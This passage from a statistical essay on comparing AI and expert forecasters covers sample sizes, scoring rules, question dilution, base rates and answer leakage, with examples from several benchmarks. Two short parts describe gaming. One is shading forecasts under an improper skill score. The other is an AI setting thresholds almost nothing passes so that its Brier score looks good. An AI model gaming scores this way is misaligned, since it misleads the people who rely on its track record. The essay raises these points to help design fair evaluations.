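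When two forecasters answer the same questions, the uncertainty term is the same for both, so their scores differ only because of resolution and reliability (calibration). The distinction helps in choosing whom to rely on, because a developer can often correct poor calibration afterwards by adjusting the stated probabilities, while poor resolution means that the forecaster doesn't know which ideas will work.

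Estimating the parts takes a lot of data, though, so with fewer than a few hundred questions the total score is more trustworthy than its parts. For *Foresight Arena*, a benchmark that compares AI forecasters with market prices, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) simulated several forecasters on about 350 questions and sorted each one's forecasts into ten groups. A forecaster that picked its probabilities at random had a measured resolution of 0.009, although its true resolution is zero. With 35 questions per group, the share of yes answers varies between groups by luck, which alone produces a resolution of about 0.006 on average. Luck inflates the reliability term in the same way. In the simulation, one artificial forecaster had a reliability of 0.005 and the market had 0.008, a difference small enough to be noise.

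### Why skill shows slowly

Now take one question with true probability p, where one forecaster says q and another says q'. Writing X for the outcome, the difference between their Brier scores is

(q' − X)² − (q − X)² = (q' − q)(q' + q − 2X)

A positive difference means that the first forecaster did better. Its average is

(q' − p)² − (q − p)²

The outcome enters only through the term −2(q' − q)X, and X has variance p(1 − p). The variance of the difference is therefore

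4p(1 − p)(q' − q)²

MacKay derives both expressions, and Lai and colleagues prove a version that covers other scores too.

Suppose the first forecaster is perfect, so q equals p, and the second is off by d. The average difference is then d², and the standard deviation is 2√(p(1 − p)) × d, which is about d when p is near one half. If d is 0.1, the second forecaster scores 0.01 worse per question on average, while luck moves the difference by about 0.1 in either direction.

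For example, suppose the true probability is 50%, the perfect forecaster says 50% and the other says 60%. The perfect forecaster scores 0.25 whatever happens. The other scores 0.16 if the answer is yes and 0.36 if it is no. The worse forecaster therefore wins half of the questions by 0.09 each and loses the other half by 0.11 each, so the perfect forecaster's average advantage is only 0.01 per question.

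Putting the mean and variance into the formula for 80% power gives

n ≈ 7.85 × 4p(1 − p)d² / d⁴ = 7.85 × 4p(1 − p) / d²

When p is near one half and the error d is 0.1, a track record needs 785 questions. It needs 197 if the error is 0.2 and 3,140 if the error is 0.05. For a record of 45 questions, the number of pairs that Wen and colleagues gave their experts, to be enough, the error would have to be about 0.42.

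By MacKay's figures, the expected gap of 0.01 equals one standard error after 100 questions, and the worse forecaster still has a 16% chance of being ahead. After 400 questions the gap is two standard errors and the chance falls to about 2%. A test with 400 questions still has a power of only about one half, because the observed gap will fall below two standard errors, the threshold for significance, about half the time. Reaching 80% power takes almost twice as many questions.

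Real comparisons are between two imperfect forecasters. Let their typical errors be a and b, where a typical error is the square root of the average squared error. If their errors are unrelated, the average squared difference between their forecasts is a² + b². With p near one half, this gives

n ≈ 7.85 × (a² + b²) / (b² − a²)²

The last column of the table comes from this formula. The column before it comes from a simulation in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019).

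| Typical errors | Expected Brier gap | Better forecaster wins over 100 questions | Questions for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.05 | 0.0025 | 73% | 3,140 |
| 0 and 0.10 | 0.0100 | 87% | 785 |
| 0.05 and 0.10 | 0.0075 | 77% | 1,745 |
| 0.10 and 0.15 | 0.0125 | 78% | 1,633 |
| 0.15 and 0.20 | 0.0175 | 76% | 1,603 |
| 0.10 and 0.20 | 0.0300 | 92% | 437 |
| 0.15 and 0.30 | 0.0675 | 97% | 194 |

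Typical errors of 15 and 20 percentage points seem a reasonable guess for a good and a fairly good forecaster on uncertain research questions, and telling the two apart takes about 1,600 questions. When both forecasters make errors of similar size, the number of questions depends almost entirely on the gap between those errors, so telling apart forecasters who are off by 10 and 15 points, or by 20 and 25, also takes roughly 1,600.

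Aldous's simulation is an independent check on the formula. He gave each contest 100 questions with true probabilities spread evenly from 5% to 95%. A forecaster with a typical error of 0.15 stated a probability 15 points too high or too low at random, and Aldous moved any forecast below 0% or above 100% to that limit. For errors of 0.15 and 0.20, the formula with his true probabilities gives a gap of 0.0175 and a standard error of 0.0205 over 100 questions, so the better forecaster should win 80% of contests. Accounting for the errors that the limits shrink lowers the gap to 0.0140 and the standard error to 0.0199. The chance of winning is then 76%, which matches his table. In his setting, 80% power requires about 1,590 questions, almost the same as in the simpler calculation.

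The better forecaster would win such a contest 76% of the time, but most of those wins would be too narrow to rule out luck. It would come out significantly ahead in only about one contest in ten. Aldous's main result, covered in a later section, concerns contests with hundreds of entrants, where luck matters even more.

### Probabilities against right and wrong

These numbers are larger than many of those for accuracy in the previous section because a 10-point error in probabilities is a much smaller difference in skill than a 10-point gap in accuracy. They don't show that scoring probabilities is worse than scoring accuracy.

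Suppose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and we compare a perfect forecaster with one who is always off by 20 points in a random direction. If we count only right and wrong answers, the two differ only when the error moves the forecast across 50%, which happens on a fifth of the questions. On those questions the two outcomes are close to equally likely, so the forecasters' overall accuracies differ by only 4 points. Detecting that difference takes about 980 questions. The Brier score needs only about 170 because it uses the error on every question. Aldous calls counting successes an extremely inefficient way to compare the ability to estimate probabilities.

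Accuracy sometimes can't be used to distinguish two forecasters. If every question has a true probability of 70%, a forecaster who says 70% and one who says 60% will always choose the same side, so their accuracy will be identical. The Brier score separates them after about 660 questions. An AI's developers can usually collect probabilities with no extra effort, so recording only which side the AI chose wastes information. Human experts need a little longer to state a probability than to pick a side, but the extra time is far less than the time they need to read the question.

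### Gaps between current models

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested six language models on 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events. The models saw only the question and could not search for information. Li and colleagues compared the models in pairs on the roughly 1,500 questions that resolved after 30 June 2025.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score 0.009 worse than the older Opus 4.1, a statistically significant difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 0.004 worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not significant. Both results roughly match the formula. If two models' probabilities typically differ by 0.15, the standard error of the gap over 1,500 questions is at most 0.15/√1,500, or about 0.004. A gap of 0.009 is then a little over two standard errors, and a gap of 0.004 is about one. On the same assumption, reliably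 detecting a true gap of 0.004 would take about 11,000 questions.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use the same variance formula to plan their benchmark. They calculate that an AI whose forecasts typically differ from the market price by 0.15 needs 348 questions to show an edge of 0.02 over the market and 1,392 to show an edge of 0.01. Their test is one-sided, meaning it checks only whether the AI is better than the market, which lowers the threshold from 1.96 to 1.645 standard errors. A two-sided test would need 442 and 1,767 questions for the same edges. An edge of 0.02 is also a large edge to assume, because even a perfect forecaster would have an edge of only 0.0225 over a market whose prices were typically off by 0.15.

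In Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's simulation, three of the artificial forecasters used the true probabilities with some noise added. After about 350 questions, they led the market by 0.003 to 0.005, and none of the leads was significant. The researchers conclude that ranking forecasters this close together would take years.

Differences in skill can be hard to detect even when nobody doubts they exist. Lai and colleagues compared US National Weather Service forecasts of rain in Queens, New York, made one to seven days ahead. Forecasts should improve as the lead time shortens. With about 660 days of data, shortening it by one day improved the Brier score in all six comparisons, by between 0.007 and 0.021, but two of those improvements were not statistically significant.

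### Bosse's simulation

In Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, Metaculus researcher Nikos Bosse simulated five forecasters. He drew 1,000 true probabilities at random between 0% and 100% and drew an outcome for each. One forecaster always gave the true probability, and the other four gave it with some noise added.

Bosse added the noise to the *log odds*, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), because moving from 94.5% to 99.5% is a much bigger change of mind than moving from 50% to 55%. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 1. At 0.5, the forecasts were off by 6.5 percentage points on average. He scored every forecaster with the log score, tested each noisy forecaster against the perfect one with a paired t-test, and repeated the process 1,000 times.

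With 100 questions, the test found a significant difference less than half the time even when the gap was fairly large. In 50-question contests, the noisiest forecaster beat the perfect one about 8% of the time, and the forecaster with half as much noise did so about 24% of the time.

The general variance formula of Lai and colleagues gives nearly the same results. For the log score, the variance of the difference between two forecasters' scores on a question is p(1 − p) times the squared gap in their log odds. For Bosse's design, this gives an upset rate over 50 questions of about 8% for the noisiest forecaster and 24% for the one with half the noise. Reaching 80% power would take roughly 190 and 750 questions, respectively.

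A commenter on the post found similar figures with a simple binomial calculation. Suppose each event has a 45% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 45% while another always says 55%. The second forecaster scores better whenever more than half of the events happen. The chance of this is 24% with 51 events and still 8% with 201.

The same discussion includes the objection that if 100 questions aren't enough to tell two forecasters apart, the difference between them may be too small to care about. This objection has some merit. Suppose a laboratory will fund a project if its chance of success is above some break-even point. A forecast that is 10 points too high changes the decision only when the break-even point lies in those 10 points, and even then the project is nearly worth funding. If break-even points are spread evenly, the error changes a tenth of decisions and costs an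 average of 5% of the stake on each of them, or 0.5% overall. The average loss is proportional to d², as is the effect on the score.

For a single decision, then, the choice between two such forecasters hardly matters. It matters more to someone who will use the same forecaster for thousands of decisions, or for a few with very high stakes, which is when people would consider delegating research judgment to an AI. A reply to the comment similarly says that a forecaster who is consistently off by 10 points is meaningfully worse.

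### Which way the assumptions err

The calculations and both simulations assume that one forecaster knows the true probabilities. They therefore understate how many questions are needed when neither forecaster is perfect, because a given gap in scores is least noisy when the better forecaster is perfect. In that case, detecting a Brier gap of 0.01 takes 785 questions. If the better forecaster has a typical error of 0.15 and the other has one of 0.18, the gap is still 0.01, but their forecasts differ more and detecting it takes about 4,300 questions.

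Once the results are in, the record-keeper doesn't need the true probabilities. They can calculate the variance from the observed differences, or bound it using the fact that p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4. With that bound, the standard error is at most the typical difference between the two forecasts divided by √n. For 100 questions and forecasts that differ by 0.1, MacKay concludes that a gap above 0.02 is unlikely to be luck. He won his first tournament by 0.002 over 64 matches, and thinks he probably got lucky.

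Assuming the questions are independent is also optimistic. If several depend on the same underlying fact, such as whether a certain kind of training works at large scale, one piece of luck affects all of them. Bosse notes that this would raise his numbers, and a later section shows by how much.

Two other simplifications make the task look harder than it is. The first sets p near one half, where luck is greatest. If the true probability is 90%, detecting an error of 0.1 takes 283 questions instead of 785. The reduction may be smaller in practice, because forecasters tend to make smaller errors on questions with an obvious answer.

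The second assumption is that the two forecasters' errors are unrelated. Aldous considers this unrealistic, since people judging the same incomplete evidence tend to err in the same direction. Shared errors bring the two forecasts closer together without changing the gap in skill, so luck affects the comparison less. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, telling a typical error of 0.15 from one of 0.20 takes about 830 questions instead of 1,600. For comparing an AI with people, 1,600 is still the safer number.

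Finally, the formula assumes that the average difference follows a bell curve. In the 2024 tournament, Metaculus found that the differences between bots and professionals were fairly symmetrical but had more extreme values than a bell curve has, so it checked its t-test by resampling the questions many times. The two methods broadly agreed, and both gave very wide intervals. With the equivalent of 47 independent questions, the 95% interval for the leading bot's average score against the professionals ran from −14 to 28 on the t-test and from −8 to 20 with resampling.

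### Does the choice of score change the power?

In theory, the log score has an advantage for telling two forecasters apart. If one of them is giving the true probabilities, the most powerful test of which one it is uses a ratio: the probability one forecaster gave the observed outcomes, divided by the probability the other gave them (the Neyman–Pearson lemma, 1933). The logarithm of that ratio is the difference between their total log scores, so a test that uses the log score should be close to the best possible. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) confirms this in simulations of forecasts for continuous quantities.

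The argument strictly applies only to one-sided tests, and in practice neither forecaster gives the true probabilities. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) adds that the lemma holds only if the test's false alarm rate is exactly the stated one, which an approximate test can't guarantee.

The log score's advantage is also small on ordinary questions. In Bosse's setting, detecting the forecaster with a noise level of 0.5 takes about 750 questions with the log score and about 810 with the Brier score. The two scores use the same forecasts and outcomes and differ only in how much they weight each question.

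The choice of score matters more for rare events. If the true probability is always 2%, detecting that a forecaster who says 0.2% is wrong takes about 1,900 questions with the Brier score and about 1,040 with the log score. Serafini and colleagues found a smaller difference when they tested two earthquake forecasts for 10,000 regions, one giving each region a 0.1% chance of an earthquake and the other a third of that. When the higher forecast was true, the log score identified it 30% of the time and the Brier score 21%. When the lower forecast was true, both scores identified it 15% of the time. The log score is therefore better at detecting forecasters who give real risks too low a probability, but it isn't more powerful in general.

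For research questions with probabilities mostly between 10% and 90%, switching between the two scores will only slightly reduce the number of questions needed. The record-keeper should still choose one before any results come in, because the two sometimes rank forecasters differently and someone choosing afterwards could pick whichever favours the AI.

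## Easy questions, base rates and leaked answers

The formulas so far assume that every question helps to separate a better forecaster from a worse one, but many don't, because everyone gets the easiest questions right and nobody can answer the hardest. A forecaster may also answer correctly by following a rule of thumb or by having seen the result.

### Dilution by easy questions

Suppose an AI is right on 60% of hard questions with two possible answers, and an expert is right on 50%, the same as guessing. Both are right on 98% of easy ones. If 80% of the questions are easy, the AI scores 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 60%, or 90.4%, and the expert scores 88.4%. The easy questions shrink the gap from 10 points to 2, and anyone who saw only the overall scores would think both were very good.

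Let f be the share of discriminating questions, meaning those that better judges tend to answer better than weaker ones. On these questions the true gap is δ, and exactly one side is right on a share D. Suppose the two sides always get the same score on all the others. Over the whole record the gap is then fδ, and exactly one side is right on a share fD. The planning formula for McNemar's test becomes

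n ≈ 7.85 × fD / (fδ)² = (1/f) × 7.85 × D / δ²

The total therefore grows by a factor of 1/f, while the number of discriminating questions needed stays the same. In the example, if the two sides' mistakes are unrelated, exactly one side is right on half of the hard questions, and the test needs 393 hard questions. If only a fifth of all questions are hard, it needs 1,963 in total.

The easy questions also add some noise. Each side gets 2% of them wrong, so if their errors are independent, exactly one side is right on about 4%. This raises the total from 1,963 to 2,578. Leaving out the easy questions would give a better test, as long as the record-keeper decides which ones are easy before seeing how the two sides did.

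Dilution is more dangerous when the claim is that an AI is "not worse" than an expert. If the two are swapped, so that the expert is right on 60% of the hard questions and the AI on 50%, the AI's overall score is only 2 points lower. With a margin of 5 points and about 1,150 questions, the AI would pass the test as "not worse" 80% of the time, even though it does no better than chance on the questions that take judgment.

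### Questions too hard for anyone

Questions that nobody can answer dilute a record in the same way. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) collects 405 tasks from physics, biology and chemistry studies published after 31 March 2025. Each task is to predict an experiment's result from a description of the experiment, by choosing among options, writing a short description or giving a number. The 15 models tested scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts scored about 20%. About 40% of the tasks are multiple-choice with three or four options, so guessing on those alone could give an overall score of 10% or more.

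If a model's mistakes are unrelated to the experts', the gap between their scores over 405 such tasks has a standard error of about 2.8 points. Even the best model's lead of about 6 points is only just significant, and correcting for its selection as the best of 15 models would weaken that result.

The experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. Their scores, and those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, vary widely with that rating:

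| Experts' rating of predictability | Tasks | Experts right | Claude Opus 4.5 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (impossible) | 65 | 3% | 12% |
| 2 | 135 | 6% | 19% |
| 3 | 49 | 12% | 15% |
| 4 | 107 | 27% | 27% |
| 5 (very feasible) | 49 | 76% | 48% |

The experts got about 82 tasks right, and 37 of those were among the 49 they rated most predictable. They got only about 10 right among the 200 tasks with the two lowest ratings. Opus 4.5 scored 23% overall, close to the experts' 20%, but the experts did far better than the model on the predictable tasks and worse on the unpredictable ones.

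The split somewhat exaggerates this contrast because the same experts gave both the ratings and the answers. An expert who knew the answer would tend to rate the task as predictable. Still, every model also did best on the tasks rated 5, so the ratings partly reflect the tasks themselves.

Building the benchmark took 7,380 hours of expert time, or about 18 hours per task, and experts scored 5% on half of the tasks. Asking a separate group of experts to rate draft questions first would take little time by comparison. The form of the question also affects accuracy. When Sehwag and colleagues removed the options from the multiple-choice questions and asked for an open answer, accuracy fell for essentially every model family.

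### Base rates and the baseline forecaster

Researchers who propose a new method usually report that it beats the older ones, partly because a method that loses is hard to publish. Suppose the new method wins in 85% of published comparisons. Someone who always picks the new method will then be right 85% of the time without knowing anything about either method, and an AI that scores 80% does worse than this rule. An AI tested on pairs drawn from published papers, such as the pairs Wen and colleagues used, should therefore be compared with the rule's score on the same pairs, which may be well above 50%.

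The share of yes answers among questions of the same kind is their base rate, b. A *baseline forecaster* assigns every question the base rate as its probability. Its expected Brier score is b(1 − b), which is 0.25 when the base rate is 50%, 0.1275 when it is 85% and 0.0475 when it is 5%. A score of 0.12 is therefore much better than the baseline on the first set of questions, barely better on the second and much worse on the third.

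Mixing questions with different base rates causes another problem, which Paleka and colleagues describe in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. Suppose 50 questions have a base rate of 50% and another 50 have a base rate of 5%. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but knows only the base rate for the other questions, and scores 0.125 overall. Another knows only the base rate for the rare events but scores 0.15 on the other questions, where knowing only the base rate would give 0.25. Its overall score is about 0.10, which is better because lower scores are better, although predicting every rare event is far more impressive.

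Good calibration doesn't show judgment either. In another of their examples, there is one question for each of 100 cardinals who could become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. One who gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest is worse calibrated but much more useful. Here the Brier score ranks them correctly, at 0.0085 for the second forecaster and 0.0099 for the first.

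### Why some skill scores are improper

A *skill score* measures the improvement over a baseline forecaster:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / baseline's score)

A skill score of 0 means the forecaster did no better than the baseline, and 1 is perfect. If the baseline always forecasts the base rate of 85%, a Brier score of 0.12 gives a skill score of 1 − 0.12/0.1275, or 0.06. Against a baseline that always forecasts 50%, the same Brier score gives a skill score of 0.52. A skill score is therefore uninformative unless the reader knows the baseline.

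Dividing by the baseline's score can also make a proper score improper, a problem Allan Murphy analysed in 1973. The baseline's score depends on how the questions turn out. When the baseline scores well, the divisor is small, so any error by the forecaster has a larger effect on the result. Forecasters can therefore improve their expected score by shading their forecasts towards outcomes on which the baseline scores well.

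For example, suppose the baseline forecast is 80% on each of ten questions, and an AI's own estimate is a 60% chance of a yes on each. The AI gets its best expected skill score by forecasting 67%. With a single question, the best forecast would be 96%. The incentive fades as the record grows, and with 100 questions the best forecast differs from 60% by only about half a percentage point.

Subtracting the two scores instead of dividing them avoids this problem, because the AI's forecasts can't change the baseline's score. The difference also fits the formula for a paired comparison, with the baseline as the second forecaster. Dividing by a number fixed in advance, such as b(1 − b) for a base rate b taken from earlier questions, avoids the problem too.

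A fair comparison also requires both sides to know the base rate. An AI trained on thousands of similar questions will have learned it, while an expert seeing the questions for the first time may assume the answers are evenly split. The AI's lead would then come from familiarity with the test. Telling the experts the base rate, or choosing questions so that half resolve each way, would remove this advantage.

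### Where a question is most informative

*Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for designing exams, gives a more precise account of which questions are worth asking. Each person has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty β and a discrimination α. The probability of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

Someone whose ability equals the question's difficulty is right half the time. The discrimination, α, determines how steeply the chance of a right answer, P, rises with ability. The *information* a question provides about a person's ability is α²P(1 − P), and the standard error of the estimated ability is 1 divided by the square root of the total information.

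Information is therefore greatest where P is 50%. If α is 1, a question provides 0.25 there but only 0.02 when P is 98%. Estimating ability with a standard error of 0.2 requires total information of 25, which takes 100 questions if P is 50% on each and about 1,280 if it is 98%. Doubling the discrimination quadruples the information.

This version of the formula suits open questions, where someone who knows nothing is almost never right. On a two-way question, a guesser is right half the time, so the probability of a correct answer becomes ½ + ½ × 1/(1 + e^(−α(θ − β))). The most information a question can provide falls to a little over a third of what it was, and a question now provides the most when the forecaster has about an 81% chance of getting it right. A two-way question that a forecaster gets right only 50% of the time is too hard to reveal anything about that forecaster's ability.

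Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, applied these methods to two seasons of a geopolitical forecasting tournament. They also adjusted for timing, because predicting an event is easier the day before than months ahead. Their models measured forecasting skill better than the simpler methods many earlier studies had used. Psychological measures such as intelligence tests helped predict later accuracy while a forecaster's record was short, but past performance became the stronger predictor as more questions resolved.

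For an AI with a short record, scores on other benchmarks are the closest equivalent to an intelligence test. Sehwag and colleagues found a correlation of 0.46 between models' scores on SciPredict and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. With about 15 models, that correlation isn't significantly different from zero.

Item response theory is of little use for comparing one AI with one expert, because estimating difficulty and discrimination requires many forecasters to answer the same questions. (ForecastBench, a benchmark that a later section covers, has many forecasters and adjusts for difficulty in a simpler way.) Item response theory in this form also assumes that a question is equally difficult for everyone, which may be false when some forecasters are people and others are language models.

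### BrainBench and the altered abstracts

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduces BrainBench, a benchmark built from 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. Neuroscientists edited each abstract to change the result, for example by turning a decrease into an increase, while keeping the text coherent. The task is to tell the original from the altered version.

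The language models averaged 81.4% and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%. Counting only answers from people in the top 20% for self-rated expertise on each case raised the human score to 66.2%. The neuroscientists had an average of 10.1 years of experience and each judged nine cases, according to The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes*.

Luck can't explain the 18-point gap. Detecting a gap that size would take about 100 cases, half as many as BrainBench has, even if each case had only one human answer and the two sides' mistakes were unrelated.

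It is less clear what the gap measures. The participants saw two complete sets of results and had to spot the real one, although The Decoder described the task as predicting whether the data would support a hypothesis. Luo and colleagues calculated how probable each version of the text was under each model and counted the more probable one as the model's answer, so the models made no explicit prediction. A model could do well because it has learned which findings are likely in neuroscience, or because an edited passage doesn't quite fit the rest of the text.

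Some evidence suggests that the test requires little of what a researcher would call judgment. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained versions of GPT-2, a small model design from 2019, on 20 years of neuroscience papers. The smallest, with 124 million parameters, matched the experts, and the largest, with 774 million, beat them. Models trained and tested on text with its letters in reverse order did just as well. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) corrected errors in that experiment and again found that small models rivalled or beat the experts.

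However, the full-size models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed between the two versions, so they must have used the rest of the abstract, including the methods. This weakens the idea that they were detecting clumsy edits. But the abstract's background, which the BrainBench editors left unchanged, may have hinted at the answer. Scientists write the background after they know the results, and they tend to introduce the ideas that the results support. A researcher deciding whether to run an experiment doesn't have this text.

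The neuroscientists had the same hints, so the models really were better at this task. A test closer to a research decision would use descriptions that scientists wrote before running the experiment, such as registered study plans.

The models and the neuroscientists also found different cases hard. A model's difficulty ranking had an average correlation of only 0.15 with the neuroscientists' ranking, compared with 0.75 between two models. Measurement error explains part of the difference, since each case had only about eight human answers. Even so, a question that separates good experts from weak ones may not do the same for models, so people who select questions should test them on both.

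### Agents that write their own questions

Whoever writes the questions has a lot of control over how hard they are. In *RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026), the AI models wrote their own. Kanke gave six models seven recent papers on language processing and asked for five small experiments inspired by each paper. Each model worked sometimes alone and sometimes as a team of several copies. For each experiment, it set a numerical threshold for the result and then gave the probability that the result would pass. Other AI agents then ran the experiments. The study produced 415 forecasts.

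The forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.192, better than the 0.240 of a baseline forecaster using the pass rate on the other six papers. Kanke also asked each model to forecast all 415 experiments in a fresh session, with no access to its earlier reasoning, so the models' results on their own questions can be compared with their results on everyone's. The baseline scores in the table are b(1 − b), where b is each model's actual pass rate.

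| Model | Share of its experiments that passed | Brier score on its own experiments | Baseline score on those | Brier score on all experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20% | 0.120 | 0.160 | 0.179 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30% | 0.169 | 0.210 | 0.182 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 38% | 0.189 | 0.236 | 0.205 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48% | 0.199 | 0.250 | 0.181 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 0.222 | 0.248 | 0.192 |
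| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 0.251 | 0.206 | 0.216 |

When each model is scored only on the experiments it proposed, GPT-6 Astra's Brier score is 0.102 lower (better) than Claude Fable 5.1's, which is a very large gap. On the full set of experiments, the gap is 0.013. Most of the larger gap arose because Astra proposed experiments whose results were easier to forecast. Kanke averaged the forecasts of all six models, and this average scored 0.133 on Astra's experiments and 0.205 on Fable's.

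Astra's experiments were easier to forecast largely because it set strict thresholds, which few results passed. It usually required the lower or upper end of a confidence interval, rather than the estimate itself, to pass the threshold. Small differences in a threshold can decide the outcome. In one case, models proposed four tests of the same hypothesis, and reviewers thought all four results supported it. The three tests with a threshold of 5 percentage points passed, and the one with a threshold of 8 failed.

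An AI could get a good score by setting thresholds that almost nothing passes. If 2% of its experiments passed and it always said 2%, its Brier score would be about 0.02. Nothing suggests that any of the models did this. Kanke told them that an experiment is useful only if its outcome isn't obvious in advance, and asked for probabilities only after they had committed to their experiments. But the models tended to rank predictable successes highly. The experiments they ranked first passed 47% of the time, compared with 29% for those they ranked last.

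Kanke's study has no human forecasts, so it can't show how the models compare with researchers. A laboratory that wants this comparison should have models and researchers forecast the same experiments, including some proposed by each group.

### What leaked answers do to a record

Leakage means that the outcome, or a strong hint of it, reaches the model through its training data, a search or the wording of the question. Suppose an AI's true accuracy is 55% and it has seen the answers to 10% of the questions. It gets all of those right and 55% of the rest, so it scores 0.10 + 0.90 × 55%, or 59.5%. In general, if a share λ of the answers leaks, an AI with true accuracy p scores p + λ(1 − p).

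Adding questions doesn't help, because the leak adds the same 4.5 points however long the record is. It only makes the false conclusion look more certain. If an expert's accuracy is also 55% and nothing leaks to the expert, a comparison on about 1,900 questions would find the AI significantly better 80% of the time.

Leaked answers affect probability scores at least as seriously. If an AI has a true Brier score of 0.24 and gives nearly perfect forecasts on the 10% of questions that leaked, its score falls to about 0.216. That 0.024 improvement is larger than the 0.0175 gap between forecasters with typical errors of 15 and 20 percentage points.

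### How answers leak and how to check

Paleka and colleagues studied tests that ask a model to "predict" events that have already happened. In these tests, a model can sometimes deduce the answer from the fact that the tester already knows it. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, and a tester uses the question in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the tester can only know the answer already if it is no. This kind of deduction was possible for at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another. A question in a 2026 record about whether anyone will reach some research milestone by 2030 would have the same problem. A tester can avoid this by using only questions whose answers could have been confirmed by now, whichever way they turned out.

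Writing questions from reports of what happened creates a similar problem. One dataset built from news articles asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would ask unless one had been found. To measure how often wording gives away the answer, Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model to answer questions using only their wording. It scored up to 80% on four-option questions, where guessing scores 25%. On yes-or-no questions from two forecasting platforms, balanced so that guessing would score 50%, it scored 55% and 59%. Anyone who writes research questions from published papers should run this check, since papers also report mostly what worked.

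Search is a third way for answers to leak. Search engines let users exclude pages published after a given date, but the dates are often wrong and people update old pages. One page dated January 2024 mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. The ranking of results can also reflect later events. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the pandemic. Searching a fixed archive of pages saved at the time solves the problem of wrong dates and later edits, and a search method built without later data reduces leaks through ranking.

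Answers can also leak through the model's own training, which may include events after its stated cutoff. When asked normally, one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o denied knowing about events after its stated cutoff of October 2023. After being told that its cutoff was November, it described a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents on 15 November. This may have been a guess, because the press had already discussed a possible meeting. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or counting only outcomes that became known after the model's release, by which time its training must have ended.

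SciPredict doesn't meet the stricter standard. Its studies date from April 2025 onwards, and some of the models it tested came out late that year. Sehwag and colleagues turned off web search, but the models could still have seen the results in training. The low scores limit how much can have leaked, though, since a model that gets 23% right can't have recalled more than 23% of the answers.

A model may also have had access to other people's forecasts. If it copies the price from a prediction market, it will match the human crowd without any forecasting skill of its own. Paleka and colleagues suggest openly giving the model the crowd's forecast and measuring how much the model improves on it.

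The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends that studies list the ways answers could still have leaked. This is sensible because tests for leakage often have little statistical power. Luo and colleagues, for example, checked that models did no better on BrainBench abstracts from early 2023, which were more likely to be in the training data, than on later ones. With 100 cases in each half of the year, such a comparison would reliably detect only a difference of about 15 points or more for a single model. Their stronger evidence is that a small model they trained from scratch, without the BrainBench abstracts or any preprints, also beat the experts.

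The surest protection is to collect the forecasts before anyone runs the experiment, as Kanke did. One of the two AI judges of novelty still rated 115 of those 415 experiments as close variants of existing work. A forecaster can legitimately use the result of a similar experiment, but an AI that has read far more papers than any expert will be able to do so more often.

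## Correlated questions and the effective sample size

Suppose a record includes ten questions about a new training technique, each asking whether it beats the standard method on a different benchmark. If the technique works on large models, most of the ten will resolve yes, and a forecaster who believed in it will get nearly all of them right, but otherwise that forecaster will get nearly all of them wrong. The ten questions therefore provide little more evidence about the forecaster's judgment than one would.

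Research questions can be correlated in other ways too. Several may come from one paper, whose authors made the same choices in every experiment. Others may use the same benchmark, which suits certain methods, or come from one laboratory, where a single bug can affect every result. The formulas so far treat all these questions as independent tests of skill, which usually makes the intervals too narrow.

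### What has to be correlated

When we compare an AI with an expert, shared luck matters only if it affects the difference between their scores. If both believe in the technique, they are right or wrong together, and the difference is zero on every question. If the AI believes in it and the expert doesn't, the AI wins or loses nearly all ten questions, so the comparison depends on one event.

For the Brier score, let qᵢ and qᵢ′ be the AI's and the expert's probabilities on question i, and let Xᵢ be the outcome. The outcome affects the score difference only through −2(qᵢ′ − qᵢ)Xᵢ. For given forecasts, the covariance between the differences on questions i and j is therefore

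4(qᵢ′ − qᵢ)(qⱼ′ − qⱼ) × Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ)

When the outcomes of two questions are positively correlated and the AI gives a higher probability than the expert on both, the differences between their scores are positively correlated too. If the AI's probability is higher on one question and lower on the other, luck on the first offsets luck on the second. The effective sample size is smallest when the AI and the expert disagree in the same direction across a whole group of correlated questions, as they will if they disagree about a fact that affects all of them.

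The differences can also be correlated when the outcomes aren't. An AI that has read every paper on some method may beat the expert on all questions about that method, however each one turns out. If the record contains many such questions, the AI will look better than it is in general.

A paired comparison removes one common source of correlation, which is that some groups of questions are harder for everybody. In Qiu's data on software tasks, a typical AI system's scores on two tasks from the same code repository had a correlation of about 0.034. Adjusting for how hard the tasks were for other systems lowered this to 0.012.

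### The design effect

Suppose a record has n questions in groups of m. Each score difference has variance σ². Two differences from the same group have correlation r, and two from different groups have none. The sum of the differences in one group then has variance

mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)r]

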